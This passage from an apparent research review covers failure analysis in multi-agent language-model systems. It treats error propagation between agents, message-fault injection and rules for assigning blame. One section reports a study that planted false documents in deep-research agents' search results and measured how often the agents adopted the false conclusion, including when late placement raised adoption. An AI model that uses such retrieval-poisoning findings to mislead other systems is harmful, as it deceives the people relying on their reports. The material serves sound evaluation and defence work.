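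Both taxonomies are harder to apply when the agents serve different people. When Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their own list of failures with MAST, they found that some acts are loyal to one client but count as failures for another. For example, an agent negotiating for a buyer should not tell the seller the buyer's highest price. Before labelling an omission, an annotator should therefore ask whether the recipient was entitled to the information.

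### When a judge mistakes a report for an error

Developers often use a language model to label messages because it can check thousands of them against a list of known facts. The labels can be badly wrong when agents discuss one another's mistakes, because the model may count a message that reports a teammate's error as a hallucination. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) found this problem in his earlier work and withdrew the claim he had based on it.

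In the experiment, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination and airport. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received everything the others wrote. A judge compared eight outputs from each trial with six facts, such as the destination and the dates, and flagged every fact that an output contradicted. The score was the share of facts it flagged.

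Sharing messages raised this score from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took the increase as a sign that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates. But the judge had instructions to count any incompatible statement, so it would also penalize a planner that correctly reported the conflict by writing "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona."

To separate the two cases, Rodrigues had three models from different companies label the saved outputs again. For each fact, the judges chose one of four labels:

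- **asserted wrong:** the output states or plans on a wrong value as its own
- **attributed:** a wrong value appears only as what someone else said, or as one side of an open conflict
- **asserted correct:** every value the output gives is right
- **absent:** the output doesn't address the fact

They also had to quote up to 12 words of evidence for each wrong or attributed value. The majority label counted.

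| What counts as an error | No messages | All messages shared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction (original judge) | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.27 |
| Any wrong value (new judges) | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.20 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.22 |
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.02 |

With the new labels, the error no longer appears to spread. The 95% confidence interval for the change in asserted errors runs from −0.046 to +0.004. Of the 50 outputs in which the planner or advisor could have picked up the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave only the right destination.

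The planner and the advisor wrote five of the eight outputs that the judge scored in each trial, and the wrong city affected two of the six facts. If all five outputs mentioned the wrong city and airport without accepting them, this reporting alone would raise the score by 5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208. The actual increase from such reporting was 0.204. A developer who used the original score to choose between systems would therefore favour agents that did not report disagreements.

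The evidence that almost no errors spread is weaker than the evidence that the judge miscounted. No person has yet checked the new labels, and the main comparison used only ten of the trials with shared messages. In 40 later trials per condition, asserted errors changed by −0.051 when two Claude judges both had to agree and by +0.016 when one was enough. Both figures are far below the original increase of 0.265. In separate trials with Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs did assert the wrong destination.

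An annotator using the new prompt would still miss the error at turn 3, because the prompt counts missing information as "absent" unless the output states a wrong value. "The contract costs $4,000 a month" would get "asserted correct" for the price and "absent" for the tax. An attributed value can also mislead. If the analyst wrote only "the researcher says it costs $4,000", the writer would probably use the figure. The four labels help identify who committed to a false value, but an annotator still has to judge what the reader would conclude.

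### A labelling procedure

Annotators should not know whether the run succeeded, because knowing can change what they label. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it the result. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them and communication errors in 34.6%. When a model labelled failed debates and knew they had failed, it found communication errors in 18.4%. Pitre and colleagues suggest that the model that didn't know the result reported minor problems that the other labelling process passed over.

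The following procedure works for a small set of runs:

1. A person who won't do the labelling removes the final score and the reference answer from each trace. The source documents and each agent's saved prompts stay in.
2. Two annotators read the trace separately. Before they see the list of kinds, each describes in plain words what is wrong with any message.
3. For every suspect message, each annotator answers the three questions and quotes the trace as evidence. For turn 3, the quotes are "excluding 20% tax" from the contract, "tax included" from the firm's question, and the message itself.
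4. Each annotator chooses one or more kinds and notes whether the sender asserted a wrong value or attributed it to someone else. A label without a quotation doesn't count. If the record doesn't show what the sender or the reader had seen, the annotator writes "cannot tell".
5. The annotators compare their labels and record how often they agreed before discussing any differences. A third person settles what remains, and the team keeps the original labels.
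6. If a model will label the remaining runs, the team first tests it on these traces. Pitre and colleagues found that models were unreliable at assigning labels straight from a whole debate, especially the finer ones, so the model should answer the same questions and supply the same quotations.

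## How a misleading message leads to later errors

Finding a misleading message doesn't prove that it caused the failure, because the reader may never have acted on it. To connect turn 3 of the contract run to the wrong total at turn 6, an investigator has to trace the false belief through five links.

| Link | In the contract run | What to look for in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Turn 3 leaves out the tax. | A difference between what the sender had seen and what it wrote |
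| Reader's belief | The analyst takes $4,000 to be the full price. | A restatement of the claim, or a number that makes sense only if the reader believed it |
| Action | At turn 4 the analyst multiplies $4,000 by twelve. | The first step whose result would have been different with the right information |
| Failed check | At turn 5 the checker approves the sum. | Who could have caught the error, and what they actually examined |
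| Outcome | At turn 6 the firm receives $48,000. | The part of the final answer that depends on the false claim |

The belief is the hardest link to prove because nobody can observe it directly. The analyst could have reached the sum at turn 4 by thinking the $4,000 included tax or by forgetting about tax. If the log contains the analyst's reasoning, that may settle the question.

For the third link, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sensibly counts altered information as affecting later work only if a later agent accepted or used it. For a message that never arrived, the paper looks for a step that could not go ahead without it.

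### Readers that give up a correct answer

Turn 3 misled the analyst, which had no way to know about the tax without the contract. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they have the source material. In each pair of agents, the first drafted an answer, and the second received the draft together with the relevant source material and gave the final answer.

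The tasks came from five benchmarks covering database queries, reading comprehension and questions that require combining facts from several passages. Each of five models served as the reader in turn. The sender was usually GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Without any planted errors, it answered 13% to 61% of the tasks incorrectly, depending on the benchmark.

Each reader first answered every question three times from the source material alone. If it was right at least twice, the question counted as one it could solve independently. The reader then answered again with the sender's message added. Because the question and the evidence stayed the same, a change in the answer is evidence that the message caused it.

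Readers went from right to wrong in 297 of 2,667 such cases, or 11.1%. The rate was 32% in the worst combination, Kimi K2.6 on the database benchmark BIRD, and 1.5% in the best. These percentages understate the effect of a wrong message, because the 2,667 cases include many where the sender was right. Stronger senders sent fewer wrong messages, but those messages could still override a reader's correct answer.

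Gong and colleagues also checked whether readers were copying the error or getting confused. Across five combinations of reader and benchmark, the reader gave the sender's specific wrong answer in 77 of the 82 switches from right to wrong. An investigator can therefore search the trace for the first appearance of the wrong value. The search works less well for omissions, since the tax disappeared at turn 3 but $48,000 first appears at turn 4.

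One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. According to the evidence provided, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. On its own, DeepSeek V3.2 answered Richter. When it saw a teammate's message that chose Wang, it wrote in its reasoning that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then answered Wang "for consistency". Two annotators read 60 such traces from the two models that reliably wrote out their reasoning. In nearly all of them, the model cited relevant evidence and still followed the wrong message. An agent checking a contract may therefore quote the right clause and still approve the wrong price.

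### Ruling out other explanations

The reader might defer to the message because it comes from a teammate. To test this, Gong and colleagues sent the same wrong messages with different descriptions of their source. The questions came from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and each reader had already answered them correctly. The table shows how many the readers got wrong after receiving the messages.

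| How the prompt introduced the wrong message | GPT-4o-mini (64 questions) | DeepSeek V3.2 (64) | Kimi K2.6 (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, with an instruction to put the evidence first | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| No message | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences between the four descriptions could be due to chance. Even telling the reader that the evidence takes precedence made no clear difference. Kimi made too few errors to draw a firm conclusion about it.

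Readers followed wrong messages even when they had answered from the evidence before seeing the draft. Another possible explanation, that a reader keeps the first answer it sees, therefore does not fully explain the errors.

Reviewing an answer could also introduce errors by itself, so Gong and colleagues gave the reader the same two-step review with and without the message. On questions that the sender got wrong, GPT-4o-mini was right only without the message 34 times and only with it 5 times. The counts were 9 and 0 for DeepSeek, and 4 and 0 for Kimi, though Kimi's are too few to be conclusive.

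In the most direct test, another model rewrote each draft to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping its format and much of the evidence it cited. On HotpotQA, corrupting correct messages lowered accuracy from 96% to 57%, and correcting wrong ones raised it from 37% to about 67%. These rewrites also changed some of the reasoning, so in a stricter version the editing model changed only the final answer and at most one sentence. GPT-4o-mini still got 12 of 48 previously correct answers wrong on one benchmark, but no reader changed more than one answer on BIRD. The stated conclusion can therefore mislead a reader by itself, though often the reasoning around it matters too.

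The study's results may not carry over to real teams, which often work from partial evidence. In the study, the source material was complete and correct, the questions had definite answers, and most of the experiments involved a single handoff.

Many copied errors were ones the reader couldn't have avoided alone. On BIRD, when the message was wrong, GPT-4o-mini copied the error and couldn't have solved the question alone in 84% of cases. In another 9%, it copied the error even though it could have solved the question. On HotpotQA, the figures were 38% and 23%. An investigator should check whether the reader could have solved the question alone before attributing an error to the reader's reliance on a message.

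### When it pays to remove suspect messages

If wrong messages override correct answers, a developer might want to delete suspicious messages before anyone reads them. The trouble is that correct messages help readers who would otherwise have failed. On BIRD, deleting a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, and deleting a correct one lowered it by 20.7. Let p be the precision of the error detector, which is the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Deleting the flagged messages pays only if

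10.9p > 20.7(1 − p),

so p must be above 20.7 ÷ 31.6, or about 66%. On a second benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA, deleting a wrong message gained only 1.7 points and deleting a correct one cost 25.4. The break-even precision there was about 94%.

Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as a detector of wrong messages. Its precision was 91.8% on BIRD and 35% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Deleting the messages it flagged raised accuracy from 40% to 46% on BIRD but lowered it from 74.2% to 73% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Precision was low on 2WikiMultihopQA largely because only 13% of the messages were wrong, so false alarms outnumbered the real errors even at a modest false-alarm rate. The 94% threshold is rough because it depends on just 16 wrong messages.

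Gong and colleagues found that telling the reader exactly which claim conflicted with which piece of evidence recovered more correct answers than a general warning that the message might contain errors. They used known errors for this part of the study, so the result shows what a perfect detector could achieve.

### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when messages go wrong on the way to the reader. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks involving a shopping site, its administration pages, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. After the sender had written a message, a program intercepted it and either deleted or delayed it, removed part of its content, altered its content, or replaced it with an old message.

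In the main experiment, 15,882 of these faults took effect. Of these, 89.4% affected later steps, and 80.2% of the runs failed. In 1,457 runs, the team succeeded even though the fault had affected later steps.

The 80.2% is an average across the three arrangements of agents that Zhou and colleagues used, and it depends heavily on how the teams communicated. Two arrangements succeeded in only about 3% of runs with a fault, while the third succeeded in 53%. The scoring was also strict. One run counted as a failure even though the team's answer matched the expected one, because a message had lost three pieces of required evidence.

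Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, 26.3% when its content had changed, and 10% when an old message had replaced a new one. When the message carrying the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, none of the failures were silent.

An agent that receives nothing may time out or report a problem, but one that receives a readable message with a piece missing usually carries on. Turn 3 has the same effect, although the researcher left out the tax and no fault occurred in transit. An investigator who starts with error messages and timeouts will tend to miss such cases, so it's better to start with what each reader needed to know and check whether it arrived.

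### A second path to the evidence

In the first of the three arrangements, a worker gathers evidence and passes it to a verifier, which passes it to a decision agent. In the second, a supervisor assigns the work and receives the evidence itself. The third, which Zhou and colleagues call "Flat", is like the first, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the decision agent.

When a fault kept the worker's message from reaching the verifier, the success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher with the extra path than without it. When a fault struck earlier, before the worker had produced the evidence, the difference was less than one point. Depending on the comparison, changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the Flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27%.

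Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the direct path carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. The result shows that an intact second copy helps, but not that sending more messages does. In the contract run, also sending turn 3 to the writer would only have repeated the omission, while sending the writer the contract text would have given it a chance to notice the tax.

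Zhou and colleagues also tested teams that checked incoming evidence and fetched it again if something was missing or inconsistent, running each condition 18 times. Without this protection, teams with a single path failed every time. With it, they succeeded every time when the fault damaged only the first delivery, but failed every time when it also damaged the refetched evidence. Flat teams kept succeeding until the fault also reached their direct path. A check is therefore useful only if the team can still get the right information.

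### Recovery matters more than the presence of an error

A team can recover from errors and succeed, so the trace of a successful run can still contain many errors. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, Flat teams succeeded in every run with a fault, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Similarly, Pitre and colleagues found errors in 91.2% of successful debates, so the presence of an error is a poor predictor of whether a debate will fail.

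They then compared how common each kind of error was in successful and failed debates, and adjusted for the different mix of datasets.

| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Recovery | 0.37 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Coordination | 0.14 | 0.53 | 3.6 |
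| Premature consensus | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 0.08 | 0.60 | 7.5 |

The last two rows are narrower labels within the broad categories. Premature consensus means agents agree before they have checked the answer. Persistent wrong framing means the group keeps a mistaken understanding of the question from round to round. This label shows the largest gap.

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, which suggests that failed debates differ mainly in what happened after the mistake. But this comparison is partly circular, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered, which makes a recovery failure easy to find. The labels also aren't fully comparable, because only the failed debates were labeled by a model that knew the outcome.

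A debate is more likely to fail when the majority starts with a wrong answer, but some groups recover. In about 61% of the debates that Pitre and colleagues tracked, the majority began with a wrong answer, and about a third of those groups ended with the right one. When the majority began with the right answer, the group lost it only about 9% of the time. Groups that started out wrong recovered in about 61% of cases on medical questions but only about 11% on ethical ones.

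The type of error also changes from round to round. Round 1 has more individual mistakes in reasoning and framing. In round 2, once agents have seen one another's answers, reasoning errors become less common and consensus errors more common. Recovery failures make up a larger share of the errors in later rounds. An investigator should therefore look closely at the first exchange of answers, when the group can adopt one agent's mistake.

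Premature consensus seems to make later corrections less effective. After it first appeared, agents ignored a correction in 16.5% of debates, 1.62 times the rate at the same stage of debates without it. They ignored a tool's result in 11.6%, 2.79 times the usual rate. These are correlations, and a hard question could cause both the premature consensus and the ignored correction.

Better access to evidence reduced failures more than adding agents did. On two benchmarks of questions that require several facts, letting agents look up sources cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team size from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

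### Do early errors do the most harm?

An early error may do the most harm because more of the later work can depend on it, but it also leaves more time for someone to notice it.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared early and late errors in deep-research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a long report. They used a tool called MisKnow-Agent to generate documents that supported a false conclusion, and inserted up to three of them into the search results at different stages. They tested two systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each on 100 tasks. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion rather than merely mentioning it.

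| When the false documents appeared | Average adoption | DeerFlow | WebThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 40.5% | 53.3% | 27.7% |
| During later searches | 44.2% | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| At the end of the last search results | 85.5% | 83.3% | 87.7% |

Agents never adopted the false conclusion in their reports without seeing the false documents. They adopted it about twice as often when the documents appeared just before they wrote the report as when the documents appeared early. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research can challenge or displace early false information. WebThinker, for instance, was fairly resistant to false documents at the start but lost this advantage when they appeared at the end.

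The middle row is harder to interpret because those documents appeared only if they matched one of the agent's later searches. The first and last rows are a fairer comparison because both put the documents directly into a list of results. The judge was reliable, agreeing with human readers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports. The main limitation for tracing messages is that these documents were search results, and a teammate's message could affect the agent differently, although the experiment with source labels gives some reason to think the difference would be small.

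Zhou and colleagues' results don't fit a simple rule about timing either. The next table shows how often teams using DeepSeek V4 Flash still succeeded on the administration tasks when one message never arrived. It includes only runs that succeeded without a fault.

| Arrangement | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost at the final handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path through a verifier | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
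| Supervisor | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In the first two arrangements, the latest loss did the most harm. The agents worked in a loop, so after losing an observation (such as a table from the site) they often got another one. Of 110 runs that lost an observation under these two arrangements, 82 later received a table, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that never received one all failed. By the final handoff, the loop had ended, so the team could not get the evidence again unless it had a direct path.

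The order was different on the forum, software and office tasks. Losing a request or an observation always caused failure there, because the agents never tried to get the information again. Flat teams often succeeded despite losing the later evidence.

An error's position in the trace is therefore less informative than whether the team could still correct it. For any suspect message, the investigator should ask whether a later step could have supplied the right information. In the contract run, the checker could have supplied it at turn 5 by opening the contract. If the writer had instead dropped the tax from a correct total at turn 6, nobody could have fixed it afterward.

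### How often readers adopt an error, and how far it spreads

The 85.5% figure measures adoption (how often the final report accepted the false conclusion), not spread (how many later steps or agents the false information reaches). A claim that appears just before the final report is likely to be adopted but can reach almost no later steps or agents.

Zhu and colleagues make a related distinction between reach, the share of tasks on which the system retrieved at least one false document, and adoption, the share of those tasks on which it adopted the false conclusion. Multiplying the two gives the overall adoption rate. In their standard set-up, WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document on 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. With Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 98% and 51%, for an overall rate of 50%. The overall rates are similar,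 but the Intern-S1-Pro system has more need of better judgement about what it reads, while the Qwen system has more to gain from better filtering of its sources.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) measured how false information spreads through a group when one member gives false testimony and another gives true testimony about the same fact. Among members who had only the true evidence in round 1, 82.87% had also picked up the false evidence by round 2. Only 38.31% of those who began with the false evidence picked up the true evidence. Of the members who had both kinds of evidence, fewer than 45% voted for the truth. However, the false testimony came from the member with the key role and the true testimony from one with a secondary role, so the role may explain some of the false testimony's advantage. The results don't show that false claims always spread better.

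Agents can also spread information without accepting it as true. In Rodrigues's trip-planning experiment, the booking agent's teammates repeated the wrong destination but nearly always attributed it to the booking agent.

The two are worth recording separately for every misleading message. Only the analyst read turn 3 directly, and it adopted the false price. The error then spread through turns 4, 5 and 6. If the writer had instead dropped the tax from a correct total at turn 6, the firm would have received the same wrong figure, but the error would not have spread to any other step.

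## Choosing a rule for which step to blame

Two investigators can agree on every event in the contract run and still name different steps as the cause of the failure. The firm would have received the right figure if the researcher had mentioned the tax at turn 3 or the checker had opened the contract at turn 5. Which step gets the blame depends on the rule the investigator applies, and researchers use at least four such rules.

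### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark together with a rule that several later studies have adopted. Let τ be a failed run and Z its outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and call the resulting run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if the correction turns the failure into a success:

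Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors, so the rule takes the earliest:

t* = min{ t : Δ(i,t) = 1 for the agent i that acted at step t }.

In the contract run, the errors at turns 3 and 5 are both decisive, and the rule selects turn 3 because it came first. *HPFA* (2026), a paper on attributing reasoning failures, justifies this choice by treating later repairable steps as consequences of the first one. That justification doesn't fit the contract run very well, because turn 3 didn't stop the checker from opening the contract.

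It also matters whether the original action was a mistake. If the planner had asked at turn 1 for "the price including tax", the researcher would probably have mentioned the tax. But the planner's original request wasn't a mistake, because the researcher could already see that the firm wanted tax included. The definition in *ReCast* (2026) requires only that a "feasible corrective action" would have saved the run, so read literally, it could blame the planner.

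Definitions also differ on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions, while *ReCast* and *HPFA* let the system carry on by itself. Suppose the planner had misspelled the supplier's name at turn 1, but the researcher had found the right contract anyway. If an investigator corrects the spelling and every later action, the run succeeds, and the investigator blames a harmless typo. If the agents carry on after the spelling is fixed, the researcher will probably leave out the tax again and the run will still fail. Letting the agents carry on is therefore the better test.

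The Who&When labels don't strictly follow the formula. Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs, and their guideline allowed "some subjectivity". If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the agent whose mistake was most serious. An expert who thought the checker's lapse was worse than the researcher's would label turn 5, although the formula gives turn 3.

*DeFA* (2026) also checks whether correcting a step would have saved the run, but when several steps qualify, it compares how directly each one explains the failure. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* blames step 16, which matches the human label.

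### The step that made failure inevitable

Chen and colleagues label TraceElephant by a different rule. They look for the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed. If K(t) is the set of feasible ways to continue after step t, the responsible step is

t* = min{ t : Z = 1 for every continuation in K(t) }.

They also consider each agent's role. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, so they blame the verifier.

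For the contract run, the answer depends on what counts as a feasible continuation:

| Assumption | Step blamed |
|---|---|
| The checker had to compare the answer with the contract. | Turn 5 |
| The checker had to check only the arithmetic, and nobody else had to consult the contract. | Turn 3 |
| Agents could do anything their tools allowed, so the writer could still have asked about tax. | Turn 6 |

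The formula doesn't mention roles, so it permits the last reading, which shifts blame towards the end of the run. Anyone using this rule should write down each agent's duties, preferably from its instructions, before deciding which one failed.

Other studies use related rules. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the "first unrecoverable critical step" and distinguishes it from the first and last failures in the run. A prompt in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tells the model to prefer the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible over the earliest deviation.

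Sometimes no step meets the definition. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 596 failed runs on airline and retail tasks. After each step, a program checked whether the remaining correct changes to the database could still produce the target state. The target became unreachable in only 66 runs, 36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the retail ones. One likely reason is that an agent can fail by giving up, which leaves the target reachable. This kind of check would also miss turn 3, because a misleading message doesn't change any records.

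### The earliest deviation

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trace each failed run to the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, even if correcting that fault alone would not have prevented the failure. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and fill in a detailed record for each. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, so they could compare the origins Claude identified with the human labels.

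| Position of the origin | Runs |
|---|---|
| Same step as the human label | 40 |
| Earlier than the human label | 37 |
| Later than the human label | 11 |

The origin and the human-labelled step were within one step of each other in 52 runs. When the origin was earlier, the median gap was three steps. Usually the team's plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents acted on it at the labelled step. When the origin was later, the human label had usually marked a real error that the agents then repaired, and a different fault caused the failure.

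Wang, Wen and colleagues regard an earlier origin as compatible with the human label because the two are answers to different questions. This view may be too generous in many cases. If correcting the plan would have saved the run, the plan would also have been to blame under the formula from Zhang and colleagues. Some of the 37 differences may therefore arise because the annotators chose the most serious mistake instead of the earliest decisive one.

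The two rules differ when a run has two independent faults. Suppose the analyst had also multiplied by eleven instead of twelve. Correcting only turn 3 would give 11 × $4,800 = $52,800, and correcting only turn 4 would give $48,000. Both answers are wrong, so neither error is decisive if the agents carry on by themselves. Under the origin rule, the investigator still blames turn 3 and can record turn 4 as a second fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second fault in 34 of the 95 runs.

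In eight of those 34 runs, the second fault was in the harness, the program that runs the agents. This prompted a text search of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, which found 26 where the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. That agent may well have made a mistake, but annotators should also be able to blame something outside the team of agents.

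Claude's judgement determined the origins but didn't affect the text search. Nobody has measured how often human annotators would agree with those origins, and Claude rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 records. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of rule matters, but the exact counts could change.

*CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives a practical way to find an origin by hand. The annotator starts at the failed test, finds the step that produced the error, and asks what led to that step. The search ends when the earlier steps contain no error. In the contract run, the search goes from the report at turn 6 to the sum at turn 4 and then to the message at turn 3, where it stops because the researcher read the contract correctly at turn 2.

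### A set of plausible steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label. Two experts may disagree about how the agents should have approached the task. If one expects a web search first and the other would accept starting with code, they will place the first mistake at different steps.

Their rule returns a set of steps, each with a reason:

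F(τ) = {(t₁, r₁), …, (t_K, r_K)}.

Here t is a step, r is the reason for blaming it, and K can vary from run to run. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs of Magentic-One and Captain-Agent. Three experts independently marked the faulty steps in every run, explained each choice and described what the agent should have done. Then In and colleagues ranked the steps by the share of experts who marked them.

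Suppose all three experts marked turn 3 of the contract run, two marked turn 5, and one marked turn 4 because the analyst should have asked about tax. The ranking would be turn 3 (100%), turn 5 (67%) and turn 4 (33%).

In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, annotators choose one critical step and mark a tolerance span around it.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Rule | Step blamed in the contract run | Best use |
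|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Turn 3 | Repairing the sender |
| Inevitable failure, with roles | Turn 5, if the checker had to consult the contract | Repairing the check |
| Earliest deviation | Turn 3 | Counting where errors enter across many runs |
| Set of plausible steps | Turns 3 and 5, possibly 4 | Choosing what to fix first when experts disagree |

A developer who wants the researcher to pass on the conditions attached to a price should look for the earliest decisive error. The inevitability rule is more useful for improving the checker, because the developer then needs to know which errors the checker should have caught.

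The original fault is more informative than the missed check when counting causes of failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. Counting all 44 as checker failures would hide these differences, which affect what a checker has to look for. It might need to find the source of a claim, or make sure the team is working on the right task.

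Better checks could still help. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. For a small number of failures, recording both the misleading message and the missed check makes sense. Re-runs can add detail, such as the last point at which the run could be rescued or Shapley shares of the blame.

The earliest-decisive rule tends to select the misleading message, while the inevitability rule tends to select the later step where its reader should have caught the error. If the checker had to consult the contract, a method that chose turn 3 would be right under the first rule and wrong under the second. Its agent accuracy would change too, since different agents wrote turns 3 and 5. Step accuracies from Who&When and TraceElephant are therefore not directly comparable, even if both benchmarks divide runs into steps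 the same way.

The two rules may differ less in practice than in definition. Chen and colleagues report that blame falls on similar kinds of agents and similar parts of the run in both benchmarks. This could mean that few runs have a checker with a clear duty, or that annotators apply both rules loosely.

The choice of label can also change how hard the problem looks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, rules that used only a step's position in the run scored as high as 0.964 under the conventional label. On the failures where a program could verify the point of no return, they scored 0.442, compared with 0.425 for random guessing.

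### How far people agree

The annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the person, and settled those cases by discussion. Together they spent about 84 hours on 184 runs, or roughly 27 minutes per run.

Other researchers measured agreement before any discussion. Most used Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), which applied the earliest-decisive rule to coding runs, reported the highest figure.

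| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Alpha | 0.72 for agents, 0.64 for steps |
| *CodeTracer* | Kappa, on 15% of runs | 0.73 for steps |
| *TrajAudit* | Kappa | 0.78 for steps |
| In and colleagues | Disagreement between two experts about whether a step was faulty | Up to about 60% |

These figures don't show which rule is clearest, because the studies used different tasks and measures. Chen and colleagues also say they divided the traces among three annotators in the first round, so it is unclear how many traces were labelled independently by more than one person.

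The way *TrajAudit* selected runs probably made agreement easier. Wang, Xie and Huo began with 500 candidate runs by single coding agents. They removed runs with ambiguous tasks and runs whose tests checked requirements missing from the task, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 runs with exactly one failing test, because several failures could make it hard to identify one earliest decisive error. The kappa of 0.78 therefore measures agreement on runs chosen partly because they were likely to have a single answer.

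They also tested the labels directly. For 30 randomly chosen runs, annotators corrected the labelled step without looking at the reference solution, and the agent continued from there. All 30 runs succeeded, which is strong evidence that the labelled steps mattered. But as Wang, Xie and Huo acknowledge, it doesn't show that each was the only cause. It also doesn't show that correcting an earlier step would have failed.

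### Do single-answer labels explain low machine scores?

Language models seem bad at failure attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer, according to In and colleagues. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the labelled step in 14.2% of runs, but some of its "wrong" answers may have been reasonable.

The MP-Bench labels support the idea that different people see different errors. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

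In and colleagues then asked six models to list and explain every error in a run. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts' ranking. Their score, nDCG, is higher when steps marked by many experts appear near the top. In its linear form, each step contributes the share of experts who marked it, divided by log₂(position + 1). Dividing the total by the best possible total gives the score.

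For the contract run, suppose the experts' ranking is turns 3, 5 and 4, as above, and a model's ranking is 5, 3 and 4. Its score is

(0.67/1 + 1/1.585 + 0.33/2) ÷ (1/1 + 0.67/1.585 + 0.33/2) ≈ 0.92.

If the single correct label were turn 3, the model's first choice would score 0.

With this form of the score, limited to the top five steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.24 for random rankings, and 0.80 on Captain-Agent runs, compared with 0.42. A model judge rated Claude's explanations about 8 out of 10 for agreement with the experts' reasoning. However, o3-mini did no better than random on the Captain-Agent runs.

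This is good evidence that models can find many of the steps that experts consider faulty, but it doesn't establish why models scored badly on Who&When. The tests by In and colleagues used different labels, scoring and numbers of attempts from the original tests by Zhang and colleagues, and mostly different models. Isolating the effect of the labels would require scoring the same predictions against both a single label and a set of labels.

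A more serious problem is that the guideline asked the experts to mark every incorrect action, including repeated ones, rather than the actions that caused the failure. Three experts could agree that turn 3 caused the contract failure but disagree about whether the analyst should have asked about tax, and MP-Bench would record that as disagreement about attribution. The experts also had no shared rule for assigning blame, and some of their differences might disappear if they had one.

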